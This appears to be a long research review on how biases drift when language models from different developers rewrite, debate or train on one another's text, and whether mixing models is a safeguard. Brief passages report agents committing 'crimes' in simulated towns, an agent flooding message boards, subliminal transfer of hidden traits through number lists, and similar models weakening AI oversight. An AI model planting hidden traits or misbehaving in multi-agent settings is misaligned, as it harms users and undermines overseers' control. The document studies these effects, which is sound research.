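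Mixing models did not remove this drift. Averaged over these six models, pairing a model with a different one instead of a copy of itself lowered agreement by only 0.03, and agreement rose by about 0.14 more during a mixed debate than during self-play. The effect depended on the partner, as Grok lowered its partners' agreement by 0.28 on average, while Nemotron raised it by 0.17. A well-chosen partner can therefore restrain the drift, but choosing one from another developer does not guarantee this.

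The design probably exaggerates the drift. The models started on opposite sides, so agreement had a lot of room to rise, and they had to fill 20 turns even if they ran out of arguments earlier. Claude Opus 4 was ready to stop after seven turns, which suggests that shorter debates would have ended with less mutual praise.

### Larger groups

Most studies of how groups of AI agents behave still run every agent on the same model, according to *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026). The paper cites one recent exception, in which different models exchanged messages in fixed networks and the content of the messages became less varied over time.

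*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) mixed six families of models in games where players decide how many tokens to contribute to a group. In all six mixed groups with an elected manager, cooperation reached 99 to 100%. The paper attributes this to the majority's norm overriding the habits of individual models. But Grok and Qwen, the two families most inclined to contribute little, reached 88% cooperation when they played together under a manager, so enforcement probably explains much of the result.

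The games without a manager are better evidence of influence between models. Four Claude agents kept a group with one Qwen agent at 99.5% cooperation for 20 rounds. But in every group that included both Qwen and Grok, those two drifted toward contributing nothing by the last round. Changing a group's members slightly can therefore change its behaviour a lot, which a weighted average of the members' habits would not predict.

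The company Emergence AI let agents govern simulated towns for 15 days, with a separate town for each of four models and a fifth for a mix of models. Fortune (2026) reports that the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town kept its whole population, while the Gemini 3 Flash town recorded 683 crimes. The GPT-5-mini town had two crimes but lasted only seven days. According to heise's *Research simulation*, the Grok 4.1 town collapsed after four days, and the mixed town ended with more than 350 crimes and three survivors.

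heise describes the mixed town as combining the worst of all the models. On these figures, it was an intermediate case, with fewer crimes than the Gemini town and more survivors than the Grok town. In Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company says that it ran each version several times with similar overall results, but the published numbers come from one run of each. Crime counts are also hard to compare between towns that lasted four, seven and 15 days.

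The longest-running mixed group is probably the AI Village, where agents from several developers share a group chat and work on goals that people set for them. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers nine months in which the agents pursued 16 goals, with 11 agents active at once by the end. In AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised*, the organisers report that a newcomer, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, may have picked up the group's bad habits. It flooded message boards for agents and then waited. The organisers caution that the Village is not a laboratory experiment, and Kimi might have behaved the same way alone.

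*Models have some pretty funny attractor states* notes that posts about consciousness are among the most popular on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In its recreation of such forum threads, Claude agents also turned to consciousness after about 20 turns. This suggests that Claude's habit of turning to this topic also appears in forum threads, but the test did not include agents from other developers, so it does not show whether such agents would have changed the subject.

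## How much models from different developers have in common, and why

Each experiment on mixed chains or conversations covers only a few models. Other studies give dozens or hundreds of models the same prompts and measure how similar their answers are. These studies don't pass text from one model to the next, so they cannot show where a chain ends up. They do give some idea of the size of the shared component, which is the part of the models' biases that mixing does not cancel.

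### Similar answers to open-ended requests

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compares models on 100 open-ended requests, picked from a collection of about 26,000 that people had sent to a chatbot. One asked for a metaphor about time, and another for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. The main results cover 25 models, each of which answered every request 50 times.

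The researchers turned the answers into embeddings and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same content and close to 0 for unrelated texts. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. The average was 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, and 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Asked for a description of slim phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our".

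Answers to different requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but this is a poor baseline, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, whoever wrote them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured a stricter baseline, using answers from 43 of the models in the original study. It compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.72 when an algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings, and 0.70 when a language model sorted them by idea. The least similar pairs of models in the original study were therefore about as similar as two answers with different ideas, and the most similar pairs were only about 0.1 above that.

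Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a real but smaller effect remains. They note that 61% of the answer pairs in the original study by Jiang and colleagues had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20% or 32% of the pairs with different ideas. But the 61% comes from a test that compared answers by the same model. It shows that models repeat themselves, and is weak evidence of how much models from different developers have in common.

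The stricter baseline may also hide part of the shared component, because the baseline uses only answers by language models. If these models all write in a similarly upbeat style, their answers will resemble one another even when the ideas differ. Human answers to the same requests would show how much of the similarity comes from the request alone. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

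The metaphors about time show how strong a shared preference can be. Of the 43 models' answers, 90% compared time to a river. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the share was 81%. Time was an extreme case, among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The river is also one of the oldest metaphors for time, so the models may simply reflect what people write.

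For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 1,250 answers from the 25 models and picked the 50 most similar to one another. On average, these came from about eight models. If each model's answers resembled only that model's other answers, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. The average of eight falls between these, so the models' answers overlap, but the models are not interchangeable.

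### Shared mistakes

Multiple-choice questions avoid the difficulties of embeddings, because two models either pick the same option or they don't. But accurate models agree often just because they are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. They used published answers from two leaderboards, websites that rank models by their test results:

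| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Average agreement when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |

Most of this agreement occurs even between models from different companies. On HELM, the researchers' regression estimates that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60% of their joint errors, and coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company adds about seven points, and having the same base architecture adds about eight. Accuracy matters more than company on HELM, where two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on about 74% of their joint errors, even if different companies made them.

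Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would also agree more often than chance. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models answered more than 12,000 questions, 160 of which every model got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine. The models may share a misconception, but an error in the answer key would produce the same result.

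Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five companies rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. They defined a model's error as its rating minus a human's. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. This probably overestimates how much the models share, because both errors contain the same human rating. If the human was unusually harsh, both models look too generous.

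### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy. They call it CAPA, and it also takes into account how much probability a model gives to each option. The observed agreement c_obs is the probability that two models pick the same option if each draws one according to its own probabilities:

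c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o)·p₂(o)

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. The agreement expected by chance is

c_exp = a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)·m

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of options in a question. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. The measure is then

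CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models answer questions with ten options, always assign 100% probability to one option, and are each right 70% of the time. By chance, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 9 = 50% of the questions. If they actually agree on 75%, their CAPA is 0.5. CAPA is 0 when two models agree only as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 when they always agree.

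Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. On two large sets of questions, the more accurate models were more similar to each other. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Greater confidence could explain part of this trend. Suppose two identical models answer questions with two options and always give the correct one a probability of 70%. Their observed agreement is 0.58, which equals the formula's value for chance agreement, so their CAPA is 0. If they instead give one option a probability of 100% each time and are right on 70% of the questions, their CAPA is 1. Models can therefore become more similar on this measure just by becoming more confident. But Kim and colleagues found the same trend without using probabilities, so confidence is unlikely to be the whole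 explanation.

Errors in the answer key are a more serious problem, because they affect both studies. If the key is wrong on 2% of the questions, all models may give the true answer to these and be marked wrong together. Suppose also that when two models are both really wrong, they give the same answer a third of the time. Two weak models that are marked wrong on the same 30% of the questions will then agree on 38% of those questions. Two strong models that are marked wrong on the same 5% will agree on 60%, although their real errors are no more alike. To test this explanation, researchers could check the key for the questions that the best models get wrong.

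### Models remain easy to tell apart

Despite these similarities, a computer can usually recognise which model wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 texts from each model and tested it on new texts. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

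Much of the difference between the models is in their choice of words, since shuffling the words of every text barely lowered the accuracy of identifying which model wrote it. The first word, or part of a word, was enough to identify the source of about half of the texts. Formatting was only a small part of the difference. When the researchers asked four smaller models for plain text without lists or bold type, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4%.

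Models can be easy to tell apart and still have a large shared component, because they can express the same ideas differently. For example, two models can both compare time to a river, one in a single sentence and the other at length. Embeddings mostly capture the shared idea, while a classifier can use any habit that distinguishes the models. Results from Schaeffer and colleagues support this explanation. Answers to different requests had an average similarity of 0.111 if the same model wrote both and 0.109 if different models did, so the embeddings hardly captured the habits by which a classifier can recognise a model.

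When Sun and colleagues had another language model rephrase or translate texts written by different models, a classifier still identified the original source more than 90% of the time, so some of the differences must lie in content, not only in style. One such difference is how much detail a model gives. GPT-4o tends to explain things in depth, while Claude is more concise.

This result also shows that text rewritten once by a different model keeps clear traces of the model before it. A reader may therefore see the habits of both models in the output of a two-model chain. Sun and colleagues did not test a long series of rewrites, so it is unclear how long the traces last.

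A classifier's accuracy shows how reliably models differ, but not by how much. If one model's texts always scored between 0.60 and 0.61 for positivity and another's always scored between 0.62 and 0.63, a classifier could separate them perfectly. Yet a chain that mixed the two models would still make a neutral text much more cheerful. Counts of shared words give a better idea of the size of the difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word overlap between two answers to the same prompt was 0.66 when they came from the same model and 0.50 when they came from different models.

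### Overlapping web data

Sun and colleagues note that developers train their models on many of the same sources, including Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. If a misconception, metaphor or habit of style is common in these sources, several models may learn it.

Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. Goel and colleagues also looked at models with Mamba, an unusual architecture, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse. This leaves training as the more likely source of the similarity, but they describe the analysis as preliminary, and it doesn't distinguish between pretraining and post-training.

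Models could resemble one another even if no two developers trained on the same web page. Any large collection of English text contains many comparisons of time to a river and few to a glacier, so two models trained on separate collections would both learn this pattern. Developers could therefore reduce the overlap in their data and still end up with similar models, unless they also chose text that differs in content and style.

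### Similar preference training

After pretraining, developers often collect human ratings of a model's answers, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these ratings, and use its scores as rewards in further training. If raters at different companies like the same kinds of answers, such as polite ones, post-training will push the companies' models toward those answers.

Goel and colleagues found that similarity rises more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training contributes to the similarity. But post-training can also make a model more confident, and CAPA is sensitive to confidence, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall trend.

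Jiang and colleagues collected 15 answers to each of 50 requests and had 25 people rate every answer. The scores of six reward models matched the average human rating less well among answers that people considered about equally good than across all the answers. They argue that reward models favour one of several equally good answers, and that training on their scores therefore makes a model's output less varied.

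However, the drop in correlation is partly statistical. If all the answers in a set have nearly the same rating, small random differences determine their order, so even a good reward model will correlate poorly with the ratings. The test also compared reward models with people rather than with one another. Models from different developers would become more similar only if their reward models favoured the same answers.

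Post-training also creates differences. Sun and colleagues compared four model families, and their classifier identified the family 87.3% of the time before post-training and 96.3% after it. Part of this increase could come from the prompts, since the models without post-training continued web texts, while the others answered users' requests. Still, the result fits the idea that developers teach their models recognisable habits, such as a typical way to begin an answer. Post-training may therefore enlarge both the shared and the model-specific components.

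### Training on other models' outputs

A developer can also train a model on text that another company's model wrote, either deliberately or because such text is now common on the web. According to Sun and colleagues, a model can inherit many of another model's habits this way. Several models then share habits that were once specific to one.

Jiang and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the similarities they found, along with shared data. They also found that OpenAI's GPT models and Qwen's commercial models were unusually similar to models from other companies. Other developers could have trained on these models' outputs, or the models could be close to the average, since a model with a small model-specific component is similar to most others.

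One pair of models stands out in the leaderboard data. On the roughly 22% of questions that both got wrong, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. General similarities in training can hardly explain such close agreement. The models might have a common origin, though Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links them, or the leaderboard's records might contain an error. Models from different companies are therefore not necessarily independent.

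### Chains before and after post-training

Perez and colleagues provide the only evidence here on causes that comes from actual chains. They took one model from Meta, Llama3-70B, and one from Mistral AI, Mixtral-8x7B, and ran single-model chains with two versions of each. The base version had gone through pretraining only, and the instruct version had also gone through post-training. The table shows how the instruct versions differed from the base versions:

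| Property | Attractor position | Attractor strength |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Little change | Stronger |
| Positivity | Little change | No clear effect described |
| Difficulty | Higher | Weaker |
| Length | Lower | No clear effect described |

The simplest interpretation is that pretraining largely determines the levels at which toxicity and positivity settle, while post-training has more influence on difficulty and length. Post-training also makes the toxicity of the chain's output depend less on the toxicity of the original text. If this is right, a mix of models with different post-training would still drift toward polite text, because that tendency comes from pretraining. The models' differences in length might offset one another more easily, since they would depend more on individual developers' choices.

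Perez and colleagues suggest that the base models were already close to human preferences on toxicity and positivity, perhaps because developers had filtered the training data. Filtering may not be needed to explain the low toxicity, since most published text is not abusive. A model that has only learned to predict ordinary text will tend to return to non-abusive text a few steps after an abusive comment.

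They also suggest that post-training strengthens the attractor for toxicity because people largely agree that insults are bad, and weakens the attractor for difficulty, which came from the data, because people disagree about how difficult a text should be. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two properties, and many other differences between toxicity and difficulty would fit the results equally well.

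Base models are not trained to follow instructions, which is a basic problem for the comparison. When asked to rephrase a text, a base model may continue it instead. Because "continue" produces stronger attractors than "rephrase", this could make the base model's attractors look stronger than if it had rephrased the text. The weaker attractor for difficulty after post-training might then only show that the instruct models followed the instruction. The change in length could have a similar cause, because post-training teaches a model when to end its answer, whereas a base model may keep writing.

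Two model families are also too few to establish a general pattern. If post-training moved a property up or down at random in each family, both families would still move in the same direction half the time. Meta and Mistral AI also each chose their own pretraining data and post-training, so a difference between their instruct models could come from either stage. A better experiment would apply the same post-training to several base models and several kinds of post-training to one base model, then run chains with all the resulting models. This would show which stage influences each attractor more.

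### What similarity scores cannot tell

A similarity score for one task may not carry over to another. Tieman and Markou (2026) tested this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* with 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6. Every model answered each of the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* 50 times. The researchers then examined whether models with similar answers also made the same mistakes on ten unrelated sets of questions.

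They found no clear link between similarity in meaning and shared mistakes. After they accounted for accuracy, the correlation between the distance of two models' answers and their shared mistakes was −0.02 (95% interval −0.11 to 0.07). Two models that write similar mottos are therefore not noticeably more likely to fail on the same questions.

A different measure did better. A compression program saves space by storing repeated patterns only once, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space when it compresses them together. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance is

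[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

If two texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance between them is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance predictable from randomly shuffled versions of the texts, so that the measure depended mainly on the order of the characters. Models that were further apart on this corrected measure shared fewer mistakes. The correlation was −0.22 after the researchers accounted for accuracy and similarity in meaning, and it was negative for all ten sets of questions. But this correlation explains only about 5% of the variation between pairs of models.

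Models that give nearly identical single answers can still diverge widely in chains. In the linear theory, suppose that two models have attractors at 0.2 and 0.8 for positivity, and that each step moves the text 2% of the remaining distance to the model's attractor. Starting from 0.5, their first versions have a positivity of 0.494 and 0.506, too small a difference to notice. After 50 steps in single-model chains, the texts are at about 0.31 and 0.69.

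Conversely, two models can look very different in a test of single answers but lead to nearly the same place. Suppose that both have an attractor at 0.5, but one removes 70% of the distance to it per step and the other only 5%. If a text starts at 0.9, the first model moves it to 0.62 in one step and the second to 0.88. After 50 steps, both models' texts are within about 0.03 of the attractor.

In Ko and Geiping's self-play debates, models started out alike and then drifted apart. To compare the pulls themselves, researchers would need to run each model alone from the same varied starting texts, as Perez and colleagues did, and compare the attractors for each property.

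## Chains in which models are trained on one another's text

In the chains described so far, only the text changed from step to step. In another kind of chain, each model is trained on text the previous model wrote, then writes text used to train the next. This can happen without anyone planning it, since machine-written text is now common on the web.

Training on another model's text can change a model's biases. A fixed model that makes one rude comment more polite will treat the next rude comment the same way. A model trained on politely rewritten comments becomes more likely to write politely in general, and training the next model on its output makes that model even more polite.

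### Model collapse

When models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare words, facts and constructions tend to disappear over successive generations. Researchers call this model collapse. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, credit Shumailov and colleagues with first formalising it in a 2024 *Nature* article.

One cause of model collapse is that every training set is finite. If a model uses an idiom once in 100,000 passages, a sample of 50,000 passages has about a 61% chance of containing no example of it for the next model to learn from. Models also introduce errors because they cannot represent every pattern in the text and because training does not find the best possible version of the model. Researchers use the term "model collapse" loosely, and Guo and colleagues mention a count of eight definitions.

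### Lines that descend from a single model

Guo and colleagues trained two models from 2023, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, on their own output for ten generations. In each generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers used them to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model (that is, to train it further on a smaller set of texts). Every generation therefore began with the same built-in biases, and changes could pass to the next generation only through the training text. In this way, the experiment resembles iterated learning, in which all learners share a prior.

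Rare sentence constructions lost the most diversity. By the tenth generation of LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter had kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "It was John who called" disappeared earlier than simple statements. Irregular verbs became regular, starting with the rare ones. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly remained until the tenth.

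To estimate how fast the lines settle, the researchers fitted the formula

Δ_n = Δ_0 · e^(−λn)

where Δ_n is the size of the change in generation n and λ is the rate at which the changes shrink. For LLaMA-2, λ was about 0.18, so each change was about 16% smaller than the one before. At this rate, 95% of the total change would be complete by generation 17. In another version of the experiment, a larger Meta model scored the passages for qualities such as consistency, and only the best 70% went into training. This filter lowered λ to about 0.09, which would put the 95% mark at about generation 33. Keeping a random 70% instead made almost no difference to the final results.

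These rates are rough. In English, the share of regular verb forms rose by 0.02 in the first generation (from 0.62 to 0.64) and by about 0.023 per generation over the last three (from 0.80 to 0.87). If λ were 0.18 for this property, the changes should have shrunk by about three quarters by then. The share had evidently not levelled off after ten generations.

Guo and colleagues interpret the end state as the model's implicit prior over natural language. They point out that five runs with different random seeds ended close together, but runs that start from the same texts could do so without an attractor. A second set of starting texts, which a program generated with perfectly regular grammar, provides better evidence. The researchers scored how systematically the form of sentences followed their meaning. The score fell from 0.41 to 0.31 for the natural texts and from 0.52 to 0.33 for the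 artificial ones. The gap between them shrank by about four fifths, which suggests a fairly strong attractor, though the comparison has only two starting points.

The experiments with LLaMA-2 and Mistral each followed a single model, so they cannot show what mixing does. But the two models drifted in much the same way. The score for form and meaning peaked in the third generation for both, at 0.47 and 0.48, and then fell, and irregular verbs declined in both. Alternating between the two models in a chain would probably do little to preserve irregular forms such as "wrung", because both models tend to regularise verbs.

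The researchers combined models from different developers only in the quality filter. When Google's Flan-T5-XL rated LLaMA-2's passages, the score for form and meaning in the tenth generation was 0.47, compared with 0.48 when the larger Meta model rated them. Guo and colleagues recommend a judge from a different family, in case a related judge prefers text like its own, but the judge's origin hardly affected the result in this test.

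### Several models that learn from a common pool

Hodel and West tested whether a group of models resists collapse better than a single model. They used two small models, OPT-125M from Meta and GPT-2 from OpenAI, but in the main experiment each group contained copies of only one of them. The copies differed because each was trained on a different part of a collection of Wikipedia articles.

Each copy then wrote continuations of the passages in its slice. The researchers pooled and shuffled all the continuations, divided them equally among the copies, and trained each copy further on its share. They repeated this for ten rounds with groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 copies. They kept training the same copies from round to round, so changes accumulated in the models as well as in the text. Guo and colleagues instead returned to the original model each time.

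To measure the damage, they calculated each model's perplexity (lower is better) on real Wikipedia text that it had not trained on. Groups of four had the best average over all ten rounds for both OPT-125M and GPT-2. A single model was best only over the first three rounds for OPT-125M and the first two for GPT-2. The groups of 16 started worst, because each copy had trained on only a sixteenth of the articles, but they improved over time.

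More diversity therefore helps only if models train on one another's text for long enough to make up for the weaker start. The best group size kept rising when the researchers ran OPT-125M for 20 rounds. With versions of the models almost three times as large, the best size after ten rounds was 16, the largest they tried, so a larger group might have done better. The averages also favour groups that start well, because early rounds count as much as late ones, so a group with a worse average could be ahead by the last round.

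Replacing 10% of the generated text with real articles each round reduced the damage, especially for a single model. The advantage of larger groups shrank but did not disappear.

### Is it the diversity that helps?

Splitting the articles among more copies also gives each copy less text to train on per round, so a copy might deteriorate less because it takes in less machine-written text. Hodel and West tested this by training single models on different amounts of their own output, and the amount made little difference. Two identical models that each trained on the full amount also collapsed, so the number of models alone did not explain the benefit.

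A fresh OPT-125M trained on the pooled text from the group of 16 did about as well as one trained on a single model's text. The researchers conclude that the benefit of pooling depends on the match between the text and the model that learns from it. A copy gains little from text that resembles its own, but another copy's text may contain patterns it has lost or never learned.

They express this idea as a difference between two distances:

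δ = W(text, truth) − W(model, truth)

Here W measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and "truth" is the distribution of real text. Training on the text should help the model if δ is clearly negative, because the text is then closer to the truth than the model is, and should harm it if δ is clearly positive.

This formula leaves out the direction of the errors, as Hodel and West acknowledge. Suppose that a model is too cheerful by 1 unit and the text is too gloomy by 1 unit. Then δ is 0, which predicts no clear effect, but training that moved the model halfway toward the text would remove its error. If the text were also too cheerful by 1 unit, δ would again be 0 and training would change nothing. The formula therefore cannot predict whether biases cancel, because that depends on whether the errors run in opposite directions.

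### A pair from two developers

In another experiment, Hodel and West paired OPT-125M with GPT-2 and compared this mixed pair with two copies of OPT-125M and with two copies of GPT-2. Both models first trained on the same articles and continued the same passages throughout, so the pairs differed only in pretraining.

GPT-2 and OPT-125M each had lower perplexity when paired with the other than when paired with a copy of itself. This is better evidence that variety helps than the translation chains in which Gemma joined Llama and Mistral, because Gemma may simply have been more accurate. If GPT-2 merely wrote better text than its partner, OPT-125M would gain from the pairing but GPT-2 would lose. Both gained, so each probably supplied something the other lacked.

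The result covers two small models from 2022 and 2019 that had no post-training, and the researchers report it only as curves. It shows only that the mixed pair did better than the uniform ones, so both models could still have deteriorated because of shared errors. Perplexity on Wikipedia text is also a poor measure of drift toward politeness or flattery.

To see what could happen to such a drift, suppose that each model reproduces the positivity of its training text with a small shift. Model A adds 0.05 per round and model B subtracts 0.01. The shared component of these shifts is their average, 0.02, and the specific components are +0.03 and −0.03. Starting from neutral text, A reaches 0.5 after ten rounds of training only on its own text, and B reaches −0.1. If both learn from an equal pool of their texts, the pool reaches 0.2, because the specific components cancel while the shared component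 accumulates over the ten rounds.

In this example the drift continues to the end of the scale, because each round starts from the shifted text and nothing pulls the models back toward a fixed point. Neutral human text would limit the drift. If it made up 10% of the training text in every round, the pool would eventually settle at 0.18, where the human text would offset each round's shift. Model A alone would settle at 0.45. Human text therefore limits even the drift that the models share, which mixing models cannot do.

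Training on a common pool may also make the models more alike. In every group that Hodel and West tested, the spread of perplexity scores on the original training articles narrowed over the ten rounds. This is only weak evidence, because the scores reflect differences between passages as well as differences between models. If the models do become more similar, a mix would gradually lose the variety that made it useful.

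### Traits hidden in numbers

Training can also transmit a trait through text that appears unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several models that anyone can download.

Researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers without telling it about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

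The teacher in this set-up is the student's own starting model with an extra instruction. That instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. Zur and colleagues hypothesize that words and numbers are linked inside a model, so that making "owl" more probable also makes, for example, "087" more probable. A student that learns to write "087" more often may therefore become more likely to write "owl". Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect depends on the few places where the teacher's numbers differ from those the student would have predicted. When they excluded these places from training, the effect disappeared.

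If this explanation is right, the transmission should largely fail between models with different origins. The link between "owl" and "087" is an accident of one model's internal structure. In a model from another developer, "087" may have no link to owls, so learning to write it would not create a preference for them. This would be the clearest case in which mixing developers removes an influence completely instead of averaging it. A model that another company had built from the same base model could still pick up the preference, because the two models would share many internal links.

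Even within one model, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used a method called LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights W₀ unchanged and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the addition, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead, possibly because a student that can change all its weights can learn the number patterns directly, without adopting the preference.

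The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before a conversation. At rank 32, a student trained with a prompt that identified it as Qwen answered "wolf" about 50% of the time when tested with the same prompt. Without the prompt, it did so 13% of the time, not far above the 9% that the researchers give as the original preference. When they switched off the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, the effect disappeared or became much weaker. Even a student of the right origin may therefore show no sign of the trait in a different context.

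The title's claim that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA may be too broad. Cloud and colleagues found strong, consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Models also differ in how susceptible they are. Nief and colleagues found the effect in Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. A failed transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.1 would be weak evidence that different origins block the effect, because Llama 3.1 did not pick up the trait even from numbers generated by Llama 3.1 itself.

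This possible protection does not extend to biases that readers can see in the text. Models from every developer have learned from ordinary text how people use polite words, so a student from any developer can learn politeness from a teacher's polite letters without sharing the teacher's accidental links between words and numbers. Likewise, if the cat-loving teacher wrote stories about cats instead of lists of numbers, any model trained on enough of those stories would probably write more about cats.

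## Using a mix of models as a safeguard

A company's AI agents might make a series of edits that each look harmless but together turn cautious notes about a product into firm promises nobody intended. One proposed safeguard is to use models from several developers.

### The case for mixing

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on how groups of AI agents can fail, recommends diversifying the models behind the agents, watching for agents that behave alike, and introducing updates gradually. Leading models cost so much to train that few companies can make them, so many agents will probably run on a handful of similar models and share their biases and security flaws. Hodel and West point to farming and banking, where uniformity has done harm. Reliance on a single crop helped potato blight spread in Ireland in the 1840s, and the similar behaviour of large, connected banks contributed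 to the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

These comparisons fit agents that work side by side better than agents in a chain. If blight kills one variety of potato, the farmer can still harvest the others. In a chain, every text passes through every model, so one bad model can damage all the texts. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that several agents can correct individual errors by voting or averaging their answers, but agents in a chain do neither.

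A better argument for mixed chains is that they limit the harm from an undiscovered flaw. Suppose each developer's model has a 10% chance of a hidden bias that would raise the positivity of every text by one unit if the model worked alone. In a chain of four models with equal pulls, one flawed model raises positivity by only about a quarter of a unit, but the chance that at least one model is flawed is 34%. The average shift is 0.1 units with or without mixing, but mixing replaces a rare large drift with a more frequent small one. This is worthwhile if a large drift does more than four times as much harm as one a quarter of its size.

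The argument depends on the flaws being independent. If all four models have the same flaw, the mix drifts by the full unit. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that models may share flaws because developers' training data overlap and models may increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. *Risk Analysis Techniques* likewise counts agents as a monoculture if they run on the same model or on similar ones.

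### Which drifts mixing can reduce

Mixing models should help most against a quirk that only one of them has. GPT-5.2 turned almost any subject into a procedure when it talked to a copy of itself, and a chain that gave most of the steps to other models would probably weaken this habit. Preferences hidden in lists of numbers may not pass between models of different origin at all. But a quirk can still spread if the model that has it has much more influence than the others, as Claude Haiku did in Ko and Geiping's debates.

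Mixing models is unlikely to remove a tendency that most assistants share, such as avoiding insults or agreeing more and more as a conversation goes on. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash official evidence on 32 Taiwanese politicians who faced recall campaigns in 2025, and asked whether voters should remove each one. On a scale from −1 (strongly against the recall) to 1 (strongly for it), the models' average answers were −0.36, −0.11 and −0.06 respectively, so all three leaned against recall. This leaning is not necessarily a fault, because the question has no agreed answer, but an operator who wanted a neutral chain would be unlikely to get one by mixing these three models.

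A mix may do more for the variety of ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of agents proposed ideas on open-ended topics. When the agents had equal standing, mixed groups produced more varied ideas over 20 topics than any single-model group. Mixing also restored variety in groups where some agents had authority over others, though the researchers tried only five topics for each kind of group. Agents that produce more varied ideas can still drift toward the same tone, for example by praising every plan they propose.

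### Facts in a chain of five developers' models

Mixing models protects facts less well than tone, because later models can rarely restore lost details. In the hidden-flaw example, a mix would therefore make damage more likely without making it much smaller. The translation chains fit this reasoning, since mixing Llama and Mistral never preserved accuracy better than using Llama alone.

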